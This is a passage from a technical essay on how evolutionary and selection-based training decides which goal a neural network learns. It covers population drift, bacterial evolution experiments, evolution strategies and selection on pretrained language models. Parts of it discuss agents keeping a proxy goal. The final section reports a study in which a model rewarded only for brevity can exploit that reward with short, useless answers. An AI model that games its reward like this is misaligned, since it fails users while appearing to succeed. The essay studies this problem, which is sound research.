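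However, the odds at 100 networks are not strong evidence that small populations end with P, because they compare P only with T. Networks with neither goal take up nearly all of the parameter space, so by the same formula, a population of 100 would spend about 80 times as long with neither goal as with P. With these numbers, P is never the most common state in the long run. Below about 170 networks, the population usually has neither goal, and above that it usually has T.

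The exponent also depends on how the algorithm replaces its members. The Wright–Fisher process replaces the whole population every generation, as most genetic algorithms do, and chooses each parent with probability proportional to fitness. Manhart and colleagues found that its exponent is close to 2(N − 1), because the number of offspring is less random than in the Moran process. With 100 networks, this changes the odds from 10 to 1 in favor of P to 10 to 1 in favor of T. Changing the order of death and reproduction matters much less. If a random member dies first and the others then compete to fill its place, a formula in *Graph-structured populations elucidate the role of deleterious mutations in long-term evolution* (Sharma, Das and colleagues, 2025) implies an exponent of N − 2.

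Sharma and colleagues also studied populations in which members can replace only their neighbors. In a star, one central member is connected to all the others, which are connected only to it. Under one set of rules, any mutant, good or bad, was less likely to take over a star than a fully mixed population. The star still reached a higher average fitness in the long run, because harmful mutants so rarely took over. A population like this would be slow to replace P with T, but it would also be less likely to lose T afterward.

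A training run may stop long before the population reaches its steady state. With 1,000 networks, the average wait for P to replace T is over 10²² generations. *Impact of population size on early adaptation* notes that in the limit of large populations with rare mutations, the process can stop altogether. Only improvements spread in that limit, so the population stays at the first genotype it reaches that has no better neighbor. The result then depends on where the population started, and the long-run formula no longer predicts it.

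The formula also requires a fixed environment. *Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life* criticizes the comparison between population size and inverse temperature for working only if the properties of the environment don't change. If a trainer keeps changing the levels, T's advantage over P changes too, and the population may never settle into a steady state.

### Drift between goals with equal scores

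If the coin is at the right-hand end of every training level, P and T have equal fitness, so they differ only in volume in the long-run formula. The population spends 1,000 times as long with P as with T, and Guess and Check would likewise end with P 1,000 times as often as with T.

The population switches between goals by drift. In a population of N, a mutant with no advantage takes over with probability 1/N. An average of N × μ such mutants appear each generation, so the replacement rate is N × μ × 1/N = μ, whatever the size of the population. On average, a T mutant that will replace P appears once in 10 million generations, and a P mutant that will replace T appears once in 10,000.

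In about one run in 1,000, T takes over first. It then has about a 90% chance of remaining after 1,000 more generations and about a 37% chance after 10,000. An early goal can therefore persist for most of a training run even though selection doesn't favor it. In a long enough run, however, drift replaces it with the simpler goal, which has more volume, even if that goal doesn't score higher.

This can happen even when the goals aren't equally fit. In a population of 1,000, a volume ratio of 1,000 to 1 outweighs a fitness advantage of up to about 0.7% in the long run. T's advantage over P in the example is 4.8%. If that advantage is proportional to the share of levels where the coin is somewhere else, making those levels one-seventh as common would shrink it enough for such a volume ratio to outweigh it.

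Drift between T and P also depends on the networks between them. If these all score badly, selection hinders the population from crossing from one to the other, and equal scores for T and P do not make crossing any easier.

The rule for ties can also matter. A hill climber that accepts any mutation that does not raise the loss will drift between equally good goals. If it accepts only mutations that lower the loss, it will keep the first goal when the scores tie exactly.

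These calculations assume that mutations are rare enough for one goal at a time to fill the population. In a genetic algorithm, nearly every copy carries noise, which gives simple goals a second advantage. If T depends on more weights than P, noise will break it more often. Suppose that mutation destroys P in 10% of copies and T in 15%. The number of intact offspring is then proportional to 1.05 × 0.90 = 0.945 for P and 1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935 for T. P therefore spreads at T's expense, even though each intact T network scores better. P's advantage is larger if the two goals score equally.

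### Replaying evolution in the laboratory

Biologists can test how much early events matter by letting the same organisms evolve many times. The best-known case is the Long-Term Evolution Experiment, which started in 1988 with 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, all from a single clone. The populations grow in a low-glucose medium, and the researchers freeze samples every 500 generations so that they can restart any population from an earlier point.

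*Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reviews an experiment in which 12 populations of *E. coli* evolved for more than 65,000 generations. All 12 became much fitter than their ancestor, with faster growth and larger cells. Many of the beneficial mutations were in the same genes across populations, but rarely at the same position. Most of the populations reached very similar fitness, but small differences persisted, which suggests that they were climbing different fitness peaks.

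Travisano and colleagues used these populations in 1995 to test whether a shared environment can erase the effects of different histories. They took a clone from each population after 2,000 generations on glucose and started three new populations from each clone. The 36 new populations then evolved for 1,000 generations on maltose instead of glucose. The clones differed greatly in their initial fitness on maltose, but their descendants quickly became similar in fitness. Cell size, which was only weakly related to fitness, depended more on history and chance.

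Fitness doesn't always converge so completely. Smith, Smith and colleagues found in *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* that both older and more recent history affected fitness itself. Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 evolution experiments on 17 species and concluded that selection is less able to make populations converge the longer they have evolved apart and the more their earlier environments differed.

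The most striking exception to the parallel evolution of the 12 populations is that one evolved the ability to grow on citrate. The growth medium has always contained citrate, but *E. coli* normally can't grow on it when oxygen is present. The population evolved this ability after more than 31,000 generations, and its numbers increased several-fold. None of the other 11 had done so by the time of the review, although it would have benefited them greatly.

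The ability may have required a single, extremely rare mutation that could have happened in any population at any time, or it may have required earlier mutations that made it possible. In a 2008 study, Blount and two colleagues tested these explanations by restarting the population from clones frozen at 16 points in its history. Over thousands of replays, the ability evolved again only in populations started from clones of generation 20,000 or later, which suggests that at least one important mutation had occurred by then.

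Later work showed why the order of events mattered. According to Blount and colleagues, *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) found that using citrate would have been slightly beneficial even to the original ancestor. But early in the experiment, mutations that improved growth on glucose were much more beneficial, and rare citrate users could not compete with bacteria that had them. Adaptation to glucose then made citrate use harmful. Further mutations later made it slightly beneficial again, when competition from other mutations had weakened, so citrate users could survive long enough to acquire the mutations that made the ability highly beneficial.

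In this case, a better solution had to wait both for a chance to survive and for a change in the rest of the genome. The waiting-time formula for P and T assumes that μ and the fitness advantage are constant, but in a neural network both could also depend on what else has evolved. As a P agent gets better at running right, seeking the coin could become harder to evolve, or even harmful, before other changes make it useful.

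Researchers disagree on how much the citrate result reveals about evolution in general. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, question the usual interpretation that it demonstrates historical contingency. Other researchers have obtained new citrate users from *E. coli*, but Blount and colleagues note that this took prolonged and intense selection for that ability. Both results can be right, because how long a trait takes to evolve depends on how strongly the environment selects for it.

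Replays of another of the 12 populations show that the variant leading early on does not always win. Woods and colleagues restarted evolution from four closely related early clones. The clones from the lineage that eventually won had lower fitness than those from the lineage that later died out, but in the replays they were more likely to produce mutations with large benefits. The difference came from an interaction between mutations at two places in the genome. A goal could likewise score worse early in training and still win if the networks that had it were easier to improve.

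Repeated results and dependence on history can also occur together. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* reports both in one experiment. It defines a mutation as contingent if its benefit depends heavily on earlier beneficial mutations. If all the populations tend to acquire the same first mutation, they can then share the later ones that depend on it.

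Digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete, are closer to trained networks, and researchers can reconstruct their entire history. In *How the footprint of history shapes the evolution of digital organisms*, Bundy, Ofria and Lenski (2021) evolved ten populations from one ancestor. They then restarted each population from three points in its history in two new environments, one similar to the old environment and one that favored different traits. In both, differences in genome length came mostly from history and chance, which indicates that selection on length was weak. For fitness, history mattered as much as adaptation in the similar environment among the populations with the longest history. In the different environment, adaptation mattered far more than history, even for those populations.

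### Weakly selected traits and behavior outside training

Cell size and genome length kept traces of history because selection did little to correct them. Training does not directly select for how an agent behaves in levels it never encounters, so that behavior might also keep traces of early goals.

Results from the bacteria support part of this argument. The 12 long-term populations have similar fitness in the environment where they evolved, but their fitness varies considerably in other conditions, such as on other nutrients. Blount and colleagues found that this pattern is common in other experiments. A high score in one environment doesn't determine how an organism will do elsewhere, and the same is true of P and T when the coin moves.

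However, bacteria that grow poorly on another nutrient lack an ability, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agents kept their skills but used them to reach the wrong place. The bacterial results show that populations with equal fitness can differ in how well they perform under conditions they weren't selected for, but they provide little evidence about whether a competent system will keep pursuing an early goal.

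A goal is also much more closely tied to fitness than genome length is. The same representation that makes an agent run right when the coin has moved also helps it finish ordinary training levels. If most changes to that representation make the agent worse at these levels, selection will protect the early goal, which could then last much longer than a trait that drifts freely. But a change that spreads because it improves jumping might alter the goal as a side effect, even though the new goal itself does not raise training scores.

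Weak selection alone doesn't preserve the effects of history indefinitely. Without selection, an early trait lasts only until drift replaces it, which takes about 10,000 generations for T in the equal-score example. Travisano and colleagues' populations spent only 1,000 generations on maltose, so the remaining effect of history on cell size could be permanent, or the populations could still have been slowly converging.

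A similar two-stage experiment with agents could separate these possibilities. Some populations would first train on levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, and others on levels where it moves around. All would then train on the first kind of level until their scores matched. At regular intervals, the experimenters would test copies of the agents on levels with the coin elsewhere, without using the results for selection. If the two groups behaved differently at first but gradually became alike, drift would be erasing the early goals. If the difference stayed the same for longer than drift should have taken to remove it, a fitness valley would be a more likely explanation. The experimenters could then look for the valley by changing the agents' goal representations directly and measuring how much their training scores fell.

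## Evolution strategies as noisy gradient descent

In a population of separate networks, a better goal spreads when networks that have it replace networks with a worse one. An evolution strategy (ES) makes small changes to a single model, so one goal can't replace another in this way. On average, these changes follow a gradient. Hill climbing and some genetic algorithms do nearly the same when their mutations are small.

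### One update, step by step

Let θ be the model's parameters and R(θ) its score. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Draw N random vectors ε₁, …, ε_N. Each contains one number per parameter, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Make N copies of the model with parameters θ + σε_i and score each one. The trainer fixes the noise size σ in advance.
3. Turn each score R_i into a normalized score Z_i = (R_i − R̄)/s, where R̄ is the average of the N scores and s is their standard deviation.
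4. Update the model by θ ← θ + α(1/N) Σ Z_i ε_i, where α is the step size.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters, x and y, and its score is −(x² + 3y²), which is highest at (0, 0). The model is at (1, 1), where it scores −4. With σ = 0.1, four copies might turn out like this:

| Copy | ε_i | Score | Z_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, −1.2) | −3.43 | 1.08 |
| 2 | (−1.0, 0.3) | −3.99 | −0.12 |
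| 3 | (1.4, 0.6) | −4.67 | −1.56 |
| 4 | (−0.6, −0.4) | −3.65 | 0.61 |

Multiplying each ε_i by its Z_i and averaging gives (−0.47, −0.63). With α = 0.1, the model moves to about (0.95, 0.94) and its score rises to −3.54. This step is about 18 degrees off the steepest direction, and more copies would usually reduce the error.

A genetic algorithm that kept only the best copy would have moved to copy 1, at (1.05, 0.88). That copy scored well because its y was lower, even though its x had moved the wrong way. Selecting a whole network keeps its harmful changes along with its useful ones, whereas the weighted average mostly cancels out the harmful ones.

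### The smoothed score

The ES scores only noisy copies, never the model itself. The quantity it improves is therefore the average score of the copies,

J(θ) = E[R(θ + σε)],

where E is the average over all possible perturbations. J is a smoothed version of R, because it averages R over a bell curve centered on θ. If the center moves slightly, the scores at individual points stay the same and only their weights change. The weight of the point θ + σε changes at the relative rate ε/σ, so

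∇J(θ) = (1/σ) E[R(θ + σε) ε].

The sum in step 4 estimates this average. Subtracting R̄ does not change its direction, because the perturbations average to zero, and dividing by s changes only its length. With many copies, the expected update is close to (ασ/s)∇J.

Researchers have disagreed about whether this is just the method of finite differences, which estimates a slope by changing the parameters slightly and comparing scores. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) compares the ES estimate with one that uses R(θ + σε) − R(θ) in place of R(θ + σε). The two estimates differ only by R(θ) times the average perturbation, which shrinks to zero as the number of copies grows. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, argue that the methods have different objectives, since traditional finite differences aim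 to improve one parameter setting and the ES improves the average over a cloud of settings. Both claims can be true because the 2020 proof uses perturbations of the same size for both methods, while Lehman and colleagues compare the ES with finite differences over tiny distances. When σ is small, J is almost the same as R, so the difference in objectives hardly matters.

### Small mutations follow the gradient

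Hill climbing accepts or rejects one mutation at a time and never averages them. Whitelam and colleagues nevertheless proved that it becomes gradient descent with Gaussian noise as mutations get smaller. Let x be the parameters, U the loss, σ the mutation size, and t the number of mutations tried. Under the strict rule, which never accepts a higher loss,

dx/dt = −(σ/√(2π)) ∇U/|∇U| + noise.

Under the looser rule, which accepts a rise of ΔU with probability e^(−βΔU),

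dx/dt = −(βσ²/2) ∇U + noise.

The strict rule's equation holds because a very small mutation changes the loss only through the part of the mutation that points along the gradient. About half the mutations point downhill, and the strict rule accepts those. If rejected mutations count as no movement, the average downhill movement per mutation is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. Movements perpendicular to the gradient are equally likely to go either way, so they average to zero.

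Any single step still goes mostly sideways. In a network with 7,489 parameters, the typical sideways movement is about 60σ per mutation, or 150 times the downhill movement. But total downhill movement grows in proportion to the number of mutations, while random sideways movement grows only with the square root of that number. If the gradient kept the same direction, downhill movement would overtake sideways movement after about 23,500 mutations. Halving the mutation size doubles the number of mutations needed to move a given distance downhill but reduces the total sideways drift by a factor of √2, so the drift approaches zero as the mutation size does.

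The proof requires the loss to be a fixed, smooth function of the parameters and the mutations to be small enough that the loss is nearly linear over each one. The looser rule also requires βΔU to be small. The proof does not depend on the network's architecture, although the architecture probably affects how small the mutations have to be.

Whitelam and colleagues checked the result by training networks to reproduce a sine wave. In a network with one hidden layer and 90 parameters, the average of 1,000 strict hill-climbing runs closely followed gradient descent, both in the loss and in individual weights. In a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, the average of 100 runs matched gradient descent on almost every parameter. Under the looser rule, individual runs looked little like gradient descent, but their average approximately followed it.

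In *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?*, Whitelam (2026) extended the proof to a simple genetic algorithm. One parent produces M mutated offspring, and the best one replaces the parent if it scores at least as well. For small mutations, this is also noisy gradient descent. With 1,000 offspring, it descends about eight times as fast per generation as hill climbing but must score 1,000 times as many networks.

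The result helps explain how random mutation can train large networks at all. One might expect its progress to fall in proportion to the number of parameters, because so few random directions are useful. Whitelam estimates that the slowdown relative to gradient descent is instead

2π × (sum of the curvatures) / (largest curvature).

Curvature measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes in a given direction. If the loss of a network with a million parameters were equally curved in every direction, mutation would be about six million times slower than gradient descent. In real networks, a few directions are sharply curved and most are nearly flat. With the curvature patterns researchers have measured, the formula gives a slowdown of roughly 25 to 470 times for the same number of parameters. Whitelam calls this a scaling argument, not a proof, because it assumes the loss curves upward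 in every direction.

### Early goals under a gradient

A learner that follows a gradient first learns whatever raises the score fastest for a small change in the parameters. It does not need a single mutation to produce a complete goal. Volume and the frequency of mutations can therefore be poor predictors of which goal it finds first.

Suppose an agent's tendencies to "go right" (P) and to "reach the coin" (T) can each vary in strength from 0 to 1, written p and t. In 98% of levels the coin is at the right-hand end, and the agent gets it unless both tendencies fail. In the other 2%, only t helps. The agent's chance of getting the coin is then

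R = 0.98 × [1 − (1 − p)(1 − t)] + 0.02 × t.

When both strengths are 0, the score rises at a rate of 0.98 with p and 1.00 with t. If p is easier to strengthen by changing the weights, the agent learns P first. Once p reaches 1, the score rises with t at a rate of only 0.02. If the agent learns T first instead, the rate for p falls to zero. Learning either goal first removes most or all of the benefit of learning the other, so the order matters for an ES or a small-step hill climber just as it does for gradient descent.

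The methods may differ in how fast they correct an early proxy. Ordinary gradient descent takes smaller steps when the slope is small, so it would move toward T at about 1/50 of its earlier speed. The step size in strict hill climbing doesn't depend on the slope. An ES with normalized scores behaves similarly, because a smaller slope also reduces s, the number it divides the scores by. With exact scores, both strict hill climbing and this kind of ES could leave P much sooner than ordinary gradient descent.

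This advantage depends on how noisy the scores are. If luck in their games causes most of the difference between copies, s stays large and the ES slows down. Curvature is a second limit. Whitelam finds that the ES can stop matching gradient descent when the slope is no longer much larger than σ times the largest curvature. A weak slope toward T may then have little effect unless the mutations are very small.

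Random perturbations can also make two ES runs with the same starting point diverge, whereas gradient descent that uses all the data at every step always takes the same path. Near a boundary between regions that lead to P and T, this noise may determine which goal a run learns.

Under the looser rule for hill climbing, but not necessarily the strict one, the starting point eventually stops mattering. Whitelam and colleagues show that, given enough time, the chance of being at a parameter setting becomes proportional to e^(−βU). If P has 1,000 times the volume of T but T's loss is 0.05 lower, T is more likely once β is above about 138.

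### Where the match fails

Larger mutations can skip over the slope that gradient descent would follow. In Whitelam and colleagues' simulations, hill climbing with fairly large mutations no longer matched gradient descent but could still learn. With very large mutations, it could not learn in a practical amount of time. A search that gets T from one rare mutation, as in the earlier population examples, is not following a gradient toward T.

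The match also fails for populations with many interacting lineages, which Whitelam and colleagues exclude. The algorithm in Whitelam's later proof has only one parent per generation, so two established goals never coexist. In a larger population, some networks can have P and others T, and a network with the average of their parameters might have neither. Similarly, if half of a set of separate runs end with P and half with T, the average path describes none of them.

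A discontinuous score may have no useful gradient. Suppose an agent scores 1 if some parameter x is above 1, and 0 otherwise. At x = 0, the slope is zero, and a hill climber that accepts ties wanders at random. The smoothed score still has a slope there. With σ = 0.5, about 2.3% of an ES's copies exceed 1, and their high scores move x upward. With σ = 0.1, practically none do, so the ES gets no useful signal either.

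### Is gradient descent a faster genetic algorithm?

Gradient descent and genetic algorithms both improve a network in small steps, but a thought experiment suggests that they differ in more than speed. In it, a network contains two identical modules that encode its goal, and a check that ruins its output if the modules differ. A random mutation will almost never change both modules in the same way, so nearly every mutation that affects the goal lowers the score. Gradient descent can change both together, because the loss falls in the direction that keeps them equal. The check would therefore protect the goal from change under a genetic algorithm but not under gradient descent.

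This is consistent with the proof that small mutations follow the gradient, because whether the safeguard works depends on the size of the mutations. If the check is smooth, the penalty for a mismatch of size σ is proportional to σ², while the gain from a useful change is proportional to σ. For small enough mutations, the gain exceeds the penalty and the safeguard fails.

However, "small enough" can be too small to be practical. Suppose each module has 1,000 weights, the check adds 100 times the squared difference between each pair of matching weights to the loss, and changing both modules together lowers the loss at a rate of 1. At σ = 0.01, a typical mutation raises the loss by about 20 through mismatches and lowers it by only about 0.01 through changes the modules share. According to Whitelam's formula, progress is fastest at a mutation size of about 0.000002. The thought experiment is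 therefore right about most genetic algorithms in practice, even though the protection is not absolute.

If the check instead requires exact equality, the loss is discontinuous and the proof doesn't apply. Mutations of any size then break the match, so all of an ES's copies would have mismatched modules and the ES would also fail to improve the goal. But an ES never scores the unperturbed model, so keeping the modules equal would have no benefit, and they would drift apart. The argument also assumes the safeguard exists and doesn't show that training would produce one.

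### A preference for robust solutions

Because the ES maximizes the average score of noisy copies, it favors solutions that still work after small random changes to their parameters. Lehman and colleagues illustrated this with two-parameter landscapes, including one where the score rises along a ridge that gradually narrows. Finite differences followed the ridge to the end, but an ES with σ = 0.12 stopped partway because further along too many of its copies fell off the sides. If T worked only with very precise weights, an ES could settle on P even though an exact copy of T would score higher.

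In another landscape, a ring of high scores surrounded a small hole where the score was zero. With σ = 0.16, the ES placed its model in the middle of the hole. Most of the copies landed on the ring and scored well, but the model itself scored zero. A trainer who uses the final model without noise may therefore get something quite different from what training rewarded.

A wide cloud can also help the search escape an early solution. An ES with σ = 0.18 crossed a gap where the score was zero, because some of its copies landed on the far side and scored well. When there was nothing better beyond the gap, it stayed where it was. Finite differences with enough momentum, which keeps the search moving in its previous direction, also crossed the gap, but they moved into the empty region even when nothing lay beyond it.

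These pictures exaggerate how far an ES searches in a large network. With 167,000 parameters and σ = 0.02, each copy is about 8 units from the model, but it moves only about 0.02 in any direction chosen beforehand. If the only route from P to T crosses a valley much wider than 0.02, the copies are very unlikely to reach the other side.

Lehman and colleagues found the same preference for robustness in a network of that size, which controlled a simulated humanoid robot. They used an ES, a genetic algorithm and the gradient-based method TRPO to train ten networks each, until the robots walked about equally well. They then made 1,000 noisy versions of each network and divided the median score by the original network's score. The ES networks kept significantly more of their performance than the others, even when the genetic algorithm's networks received only the noise they had trained with, which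 was about nine times smaller. This is good evidence that the methods reached different kinds of solution, but it doesn't show that the robots pursued different goals.

### Flat minima

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima*, studied this preference mathematically. Their method scores two copies with opposite perturbations at each step. For a loss f and noise size λ, it minimizes on average

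f(x) + (λ²/2) Tr(∇²f(x)),

leaving out smaller terms. Tr(∇²f(x)) is the sum of the curvatures in all directions, so among solutions with equal loss, the method favors the flattest. The strength of this preference grows with the square of the noise size.

In the one-dimensional version of their simplest example, two weights y and z must multiply to 1. At any exact solution, the total curvature is y² + z², which is 2 for weights of 1 and 1 but about 16 for weights of 4 and 0.25. Ordinary gradient descent roughly preserves the initial imbalance between the weights, whereas the noisy method gradually evens them out. If y and z are successive weights in a linear network, both solutions compute the same function. A preference for flat solutions can therefore change how a network encodes its goal without changing the goal.

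Zhang and colleagues proved that the method finds approximately the flattest solution if the loss is smooth and convex (shaped like a bowl, possibly with a flat bottom). Their bound on the number of steps grows with the fourth power of the number of parameters, and large networks don't have convex losses, so the proof has little bearing on them. In their tests on convex classification problems with 10,000 parameters, the method consistently found flatter solutions than gradient descent. When they fine-tuned a language model, both methods reduced the curvature, and gradient descent usually ended with the flatter solution. Gradient descent may have its own bias toward flatness, which researchers have linked to large step sizes, so the preference may not be unique to selection.

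### Survival of the flattest

Populations can favor robustness without averaging any parameters. *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001) describes an experiment with 40 pairs of populations of self-copying computer programs. The populations in each pair shared an ancestor and an environment, but one had four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the pairs, the dominant program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. When the researchers made the two programs in each of these pairs compete, the faster one won at low mutation rates, but at high rates the slower one won in all 12 pairs. They called this "survival of the flattest".

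Wilke and Adami (2003) explain the result in *Evolution of mutational robustness*. A lineage's growth rate is its copying speed multiplied by the share of its offspring that still work. If each copy has μ mutations on average and a fraction α of mutations are fatal, that share is about e^(−αμ). In their example, one lineage copies itself 10% faster but has α = 0.4, while the other has α = 0.2. The slower lineage wins if μ is above about 0.48.

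A robust variant can take over a population even if it starts as a single mutant among rivals that copy themselves faster. According to Wilke and Adami, its chance of doing so depends mainly on how well its mutated descendants do, and only slightly on its own copying speed. An early goal with a high score could therefore lose to a later goal that scores lower but is harder to break. Elitism would weaken this effect in a genetic algorithm, because the highest-scoring network always gets one unmutated copy.

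The evidence from outside computers was weaker. Wilke and Adami noted that virologists had not clearly shown a slower virus displacing a faster one for this reason, even though RNA viruses have very high mutation rates.

### When robust solutions are simple

A simple solution leaves more weights free, which gives it a large volume and often makes it robust, because noise in a free weight does no harm. In the rough model where P requires four weights and T requires seven, suppose noise leaves each required weight within its range 95% of the time. Then 81% of P's offspring and 70% of T's keep their goal. After multiplying by fitness, P has 0.855 intact offspring for every 0.768 of T's, so selection favors P.

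Redundancy can make a more complex solution more robust. If a T network had three separate copies of its seven-weight mechanism and followed the majority, 78% of its offspring would keep the goal, assuming noise never breaks the voting. T would then have 0.860 intact offspring and narrowly beat the ordinary P network. P could regain the lead by tripling its own mechanism, but would then use 12 weights instead of four. In either case, selection for robustness would have made the winning network more complicated.

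Something like this may have happened in the digital organisms. Wilke and Adami report that programs of fixed length became more robust at high mutation rates, usually by giving up speed. This seemed to involve adding redundancy and losing highly optimized functions, though they say the mechanism is not well understood.

Robustness can also shorten a network's description, because each weight can be recorded less precisely. Lehman and colleagues suggested this possibility but did not test it. A network that tolerates noise nine times as large needs about three fewer bits per weight, or roughly half a million fewer bits for the humanoid controller. But a shorter description of the weights doesn't necessarily mean that the goal is simple, since a complicated goal stored redundantly could also tolerate imprecise weights.

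Simplicity alone therefore can't predict whether an ES will favor P or T. A more direct test would be to take agents with each goal, add noise of the size used in training, and compare their average scores on the training levels. If the noisy T agents scored higher, the ES's objective would favor T even if P were simpler, though the ES might still fail to move from P to T.

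## Selection applied to pretrained language models

Developers apply selection to a large language model after gradient descent has trained it to predict enormous amounts of text, and usually to follow instructions as well. Selection therefore starts from a model that already has many concepts, skills and habits, rather than from random weights.

The goal that selection finds first in a pretrained model depends largely on pretraining. A network with random weights has to find the goal "go right" by chance, whereas a pretrained model may already represent coins, directions and instructions. Even a complicated goal can be one small change away if pretraining has supplied most of its parts, because the relevant complexity is conditional: it counts only what must be added to what the model already represents.

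### Random changes to a pretrained model

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) showed that pretraining determined which behaviors random weight changes could produce in a small network that predicts how a curve continues. They made 1,000 copies of the network, added a little random noise to each copy's weights, and tested how each one continued a straight line. Without pretraining, the noise hardly affected the predictions, and no copy came close to the right answer. After pretraining on several kinds of curve, including sine waves, lines and square waves, the copies continued the line in many different ways that resembled those curves, and a few were accurate. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network was already almost perfect, and the copies' predictions barely differed.

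They then did the same with Qwen2.5 language models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. For a model with parameters θ and score s, they define the solution density as

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m],

the probability that random noise ε raises the score by at least m. The density rose steadily with model size, for several values of m. On some tasks, most random changes improved the model.

The improved copies were specialists. Gan and Isola ranked 500 noisy copies on each of seven tasks in mathematics, programming, writing and chemistry, and computed one minus the average correlation between the rankings. The result is 0 if the same copies are best at everything and about 1 if the rankings are unrelated. This measure rose with model size, so in larger models a copy's success at one task was less correlated with its success at another.

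These findings led to a training method called RandOpt, which is essentially best-of-n selection around a pretrained model. It makes up to 5,000 noisy copies of the model, scores them all on a small training set, keeps the best 50, and combines their answers to each new question by vote. With the same training compute, it mostly matched or beat ES and two gradient-based reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. The comparison favored RandOpt, because PPO and GRPO gave only one answer to each question. In one test where PPO, GRPO and ES also used a vote over 50 answers, all three reached about 79%.

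When Gan and Isola applied RandOpt to models without pretraining, accuracy stayed near zero at every model size. That fits Scherlis and Belrose's estimate of how rarely random weights would behave like a trained language model. Guess and Check succeeds on pretrained models because gradient descent has already done nearly all of the searching.

A model's score can also rise without the model learning a new skill. Gan and Isola examined the gains of a three-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. About 60% of the questions it newly got right were ones the original model had already solved but answered in a format that the automatic checker rejected. The original model had answered the rest incorrectly.

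### Random biases on a frozen model

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (October 2026), Dufour, Gardès and colleagues reproduced these gains but questioned the explanation for them. Adding noise to only one of the model's layers recovered much of the improvement. They then experimented without changing any weights.

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score called a logit. Dufour and colleagues drew one random number for each token in the vocabulary and added it to that token's logit at every step and for every question. Each set of random numbers defined one "copy" of the model. They kept the 50 best-scoring copies and combined their answers by voting, as in RandOpt.

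The table gives the percentage of correct answers for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. The weight-noise results come from 5,000 candidates and the output-bias results from 1,000. "Sampling" means voting over ordinary random answers from the original model, without selection. The last column gives results for a single model made by averaging the selected copies' weights.

| Task | Original | Weight noise | Output bias | Sampling | Averaged weights |
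|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 66.6 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 68.4 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.8 | 91.9 | 89.4 | 87.6 |
| MATH-500 | 63.3 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 77.7 | 62.0 |
| USPTO (chemistry) | 28.6 | 42.6 | 42.7 | 36.3 | 31.9 |

In a larger comparison with equal numbers of candidates, the two kinds of noise were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each was better on three of the other six. Dufour and colleagues conclude that the gains come from varied answers, selection and voting, and do not require specialist networks near the original. For strong models, varied answers and voting were often enough without selection.

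In the chemistry task, selection based only on a score favored a simple proxy, a preference for one answer, rather than new expertise. The model has to name the type of a chemical reaction, and some types are more common than others. With weight noise, the score of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, rose to 24.9%, but the selected copies gave the most common type as their answer to 76% of the questions. Always giving that answer would have scored 31.9%.

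Dufour and colleagues do not deny that nearby specialists exist. Their language models had at most seven billion parameters, while Gan and Isola found the highest densities at 32 billion. They also argue that small weight changes act mainly by shifting the logits linearly, but this approximation gets worse as the noise grows. At a noise size of 0.001, it reproduced 89.7% of the changes in which token the model chose, compared with 47.2% at 0.004 and 25.3% at 0.006. Gan and Isola measured density at 0.005, although in different models, so the linear account may miss much of their noise's effect.

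### New goals or existing behaviors

Both explanations suggest that selection mostly picks among things pretraining has already supplied, but they differ on what it picks. If Gan and Isola are right, some nearby networks work through problems differently, and one of them might also have a different goal representation. If the output-bias account is right, selection can raise the score without changing any internal representation, by favoring answers the model could already give.

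The effect of output biases depends strongly on the model's existing behavior. Suppose the model can write only one of two tokens, A or B, and always writes the more probable one. Adding a bias to each token's logit multiplies the odds between them by e raised to the difference between the biases. If A has a probability of 5%, its bias must exceed B's by at least ln 19, or about 2.9, for the model to write it. When each bias is drawn independently from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, this happens in about 2% of draws. If A has a probability of one in a million, the required difference is 13.8, which occurs less than once in 10²² draws. Selection can therefore easily bring out a behavior that the model already shows occasionally, but a behavior that the model almost never produces will practically never appear for selection to act on.

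One changed token can still have large effects, because everything the model writes afterward depends on it. For example, a bias toward words that begin a careful check of the answer might bring out a different way of reasoning. A similar bias could bring out an undesirable tendency that the model picked up in pretraining and normally shows in only a few percent of its answers.

These experiments are weaker evidence about ES, which produces one model rather than 50 that vote. The last column of the table shows that averaging the selected copies' weights left the model almost where it started. ES also averages its perturbations, but it does so over hundreds of successive rounds, so it can reach weights that a single round of random perturbations cannot.

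In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026) used ES to raise one model's accuracy on Sudoku from 2.5% to 69.5%, and another's on the ARC-AGI puzzles from 0.2% to 29.5%. But a low starting score does not prove that the model lacked the skill, as the formatting errors on GSM8K show. Pass@k can help because it counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. If training raises the score for one attempt but not for many, it has probably made existing solutions more reliable. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) uses pass@k to compare models trained by ES and by reinforcement learning on mathematics.

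### Reward hacking under ES and GRPO

Qiu and colleagues also ran the experiment closest to the question of goals. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions concisely, rewarding only brevity and not correctness. Brevity is a proxy for what a user would want, a short and correct answer. A model can exploit this reward by writing something very short and useless, a form of reward hacking.

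They compared ES with GRPO, which has the model write several answers to the same question and uses backpropagation to make the above-average ones more likely. To keep GRPO from changing the model too much, developers often add a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original ones. A coefficient β sets the penalty's strength. They used no such penalty with ES.

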